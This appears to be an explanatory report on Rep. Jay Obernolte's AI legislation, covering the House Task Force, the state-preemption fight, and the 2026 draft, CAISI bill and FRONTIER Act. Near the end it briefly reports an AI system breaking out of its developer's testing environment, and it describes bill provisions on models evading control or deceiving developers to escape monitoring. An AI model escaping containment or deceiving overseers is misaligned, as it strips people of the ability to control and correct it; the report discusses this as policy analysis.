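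The report was less ambitious than planned. The February announcement had promised "bipartisan policy proposals", and Obernolte had told Fox News that the report would set out a regulatory framework. In December, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024) mentioned only principles and recommendations. Lieu called the report "only the first step". Agreement among 24 members as far apart as Ocasio-Cortez and Issa was an achievement, but they reached it partly by leaving the hardest choices to later Congresses.

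### What became law

When the Task Force began, Beyer hoped to pass four to six "foundational bills" by the end of 2024. Congress included some AI provisions in its annual defence bills but passed no major AI law in those two years.

Obernolte's best-known AI bill was the CREATE AI Act, which he introduced in July 2023 with Eshoo, Beyer and the Texas Republican Michael McCaul. It would have established a National AI Research Resource to give academics and students access to computing power and data they could not otherwise afford. He wanted to counter the concentration of research in big companies. The Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024, but the full House never voted on it. The National Science Foundation had started a pilot of the resource that January under an order from President Biden, so researchers got some of the benefit, but no law made the program permanent.

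The same committee approved Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have given NIST a permanent centre for testing AI and developing standards, but that bill also died when the session ended. His March 2023 bill to help the Defense Department buy AI-based cybersecurity tools did not pass as a separate law. He supported a bill to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue those responsible. The Senate passed its own version in July 2024, but the House did not take it up.

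Privacy legislation also stalled. In May 2023 Obernolte was "cautiously optimistic" that a federal law would pass within a year or so. The House Energy and Commerce Committee was due to vote on a new privacy bill in June 2024, but its leaders cancelled the meeting and the bill went no further.

Obernolte could get technical legislation passed in other fields. A fusion energy measure he led with Beyer, Lori Trahan and Chuck Fleischmann became law in July 2024 as part of a larger nuclear energy bill. On AI, his colleagues' trust gave him influence over what the House studied and recommended, but party leaders still decided which bills reached the floor. Craig Albright, a lobbyist for the software industry group BSA, told Bloomberg Government that part of Obernolte's task would be to convince those leaders to take up AI.

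In June 2025 Beyer still hoped for action later that year, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). Obernolte and Lieu did not introduce a bill to enact many of the recommendations until April 2026, sixteen months after the report.

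## What has Obernolte done with that role since 2025?

Since 2025, Obernolte has mainly worked to have federal law override state AI laws. In 2025 he supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In 2026 he worked with Democrats on bills that combine a narrower override with federal duties for the largest AI developers. A House committee unanimously approved a bill on AI testing in June. The most important bill, on frontier models, was still waiting for a committee vote in September.

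### The new posts

At the start of 2025 Obernolte became chairman of the House Science subcommittee on research and technology. The subcommittee oversees the National Science Foundation and NIST, including NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which develops AI standards and tests AI models. He also kept his seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee.

Since April 2026, Obernolte has chaired the House Republican Policy Committee, a party body that works out common positions. Bills don't pass through it, so the post gives him no formal power over them, but it brings him into regular contact with the leaders who decide what reaches the floor.

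### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. States and cities could not have enforced most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, though laws that treat AI like any other technology would have been exempt. Obernolte defended the ban in the Energy and Commerce Committee, pointing to the more than a thousand AI bills then pending in state legislatures. Five months earlier, his Task Force had taken no side on preemption. He voted for the whole bill when the House passed it by 215 to 214 on May 22.

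The package moved under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senators therefore made the ban a condition for federal broadband money. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children and musicians. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. By then even Cruz voted for removal, so the count overstates how many senators opposed the ban.

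House Republican leaders tried again in late November, through the annual defence bill, and failed despite Trump's support. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump also used the order to request a proposal for a federal law, which Congress would have to pass.

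### The June draft

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so preemption needs Democratic votes. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte tried for months to find a Democratic partner before he persuaded Lori Trahan. She wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her.

Their 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), came out on June 4. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb shows how large that is:

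training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. A model with half as many parameters would take 6 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold, unless later training, which the draft also counts, made up the difference.

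The heaviest duties, listed in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, protecting their models from theft and deciding when to release a model or use it internally. They must also hire a licensed outside organisation to check whether they follow the plan and whether it is good enough. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines reach $1 million a day.

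Much of this comes from California's SB 53, a 2025 law with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same 15-day deadline. The licensed audits go further than SB 53, and the rest of the draft covers much more than frontier models. For example, an employer that gives notice of mass layoffs would have to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses.

In exchange, for three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The licensed audits would expire at the same time unless Congress renewed them. The override covered every AI model, but the federal duties covered only frontier models, so a small developer would have been free of state development rules without getting federal ones. States could still regulate how people use AI once it is on the market.

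### The CAISI bill

The Commerce Department set up CAISI, so a later administration could close it. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would make it permanent. Obernolte introduced the bill on June 18 with North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee and three Republicans. It would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the acronym.

The bill puts no duties on companies, so it sets no threshold for computing power or company size. According to Modern Action, a website that explains legislation, companies could choose whether to join the testing, and the centre could not regulate them. The bill also leaves state laws unchanged. That helps explain why the Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none on June 25.

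The committee postponed the debate over funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's current maximum. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in the June draft, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Either figure would only be a ceiling, since Congress decides actual spending separately each year.

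The committee also approved the CREATE AI Act, his bill on computing power for researchers, which had expired at the end of the previous Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years.

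| Developer | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk plan, register, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

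The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own plan, while the licensed organisation judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough, and must report at least every six months. The July bill requires a licensed audit for fewer companies than the June draft, which covered every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because 1% of $5 trillion is $50 billion. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against money, or whether people who gain nothing from a model should bear its risks.

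The bill also adds a power, not mentioned in the draft's summary, for the commerce secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final one would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way.

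A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules. That official could raise the computing and company-size thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Developers could eventually train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

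The override is narrower than in June but has no end date. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The word "new" may be disputed in court because California's law is already in force. But the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which supports Trahan's reading.

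### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained the trillion-parameter model described above and offers it in California as a companion chatbot. The company earned $700 million last year and $1.5 billion over three years, and it spent $6 billion on AI development in those three years. The June draft would require it to have a licensed audit. The FRONTIER Act would classify it as a large developer but not a very large one, so it would need only the ordinary yearly audit.

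Its state obligations would also differ:

- SB 53's rules on risk plans and incident reports would give way under both measures, for three years under the draft and indefinitely under the FRONTIER Act.
- California's AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the June draft would override it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because its disclosures don't concern catastrophic risk.
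- California's companion chatbot law, which requires safeguards for users at risk of suicide, would survive both, because it regulates a product already on the market.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. The June draft had a whistleblower section, but the FRONTIER Act has none. California's protections would probably survive because they fall outside the bill's three areas, but workers in states without such a law would not get the protections the draft offered.

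### Objections and replies

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates opposed the June draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The headline overstates the draft's effect, because the draft exempted general consumer law and rules on the use of AI. But the critics had a point about rules that apply before a model's release. Under the draft, for example, a state could not have required developers to test models for racial bias during training, even though the harm would appear later.

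Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake", since states had acted on technology when Congress had not. Obernolte's side replies that companies should not face a patchwork of state rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports both measures, said in the announcement from Obernolte's office that advice from researchers and civil society had improved the July bill. The narrower override partly addresses Carson's objection. But the missing end date strengthens it, because opponents would have to pass a new law to end the override, while under the June draft they could wait for it to expire.

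Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The July bill comes closer to that on frontier safety, with emergency orders, faster incident reports and minimum requirements for risk plans.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it licenses organisations to judge safeguards instead of fixing technical standards in law, where they would soon be out of date. This approach depends on the organisations being independent of the companies that hire them. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and lets the under secretary revoke licences, but it also shields the organisations from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes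 a catastrophe. That protection may be necessary to attract any candidates, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

The FRONTIER Act's co-sponsors also want more. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it "not perfect" on the day it was introduced. That same week, according to Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Subramanyam asked for containment rules after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The bill requires developers to report a loss of control, and its security provisions protect models from theft, but it doesn't specify how to keep a model inside its test environment. The under secretary could add such a rule but would not have to.

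The Revolving Door Project attacked Obernolte from further left in July, in a profile with "AI Villains" in its title. The label fits his support for the ten-year ban better than the FRONTIER Act, which could expose executives to prison. By contrast, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and two days before the June draft Trump had ordered only voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Obernolte therefore has to make the rules strong enough to keep Democrats' support without losing Trump's.

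### Has Obernolte changed his mind about risk?

In 2023 and 2024, Obernolte played down the danger of "evil robots", but both of his 2026 legislative texts define catastrophic risk to include a model that evades its developer's control and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The FRONTIER Act also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if the deception indicates a higher catastrophic risk.

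Obernolte's own view is less clear. He said in July that the bill "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk", but he did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was or take back his earlier remarks. The bill is also a compromise between Obernolte and five other sponsors, including Scott Franklin, who had asked the Task Force to consider threats to humanity's existence. Obernolte still has his older concerns, and he warned again at the June committee meeting that advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

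His view of regulation has shifted more visibly. The under secretary would fill the gap that sectoral regulation leaves for general models. This post is much narrower than the general AI agency Ted Lieu wanted in 2023, but supporting it means accepting part of Lieu's argument.

### Where the bills and his posts stand

The June draft was a text for comment, and its main parts have continued as separate bills. The CAISI bill and the CREATE AI Act have committee approval but still need votes in the full House and the Senate. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote that month, but there is no sign that one took place. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have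 to reintroduce it.

Obernolte will then be in the minority. The new Democratic majority will choose the committee chairs, so he will lose his subcommittee chairmanship and can at most be the subcommittee's ranking member. The Policy Committee post is a party office that doesn't depend on who controls the House, so he can keep it if his Republican colleagues choose him again.
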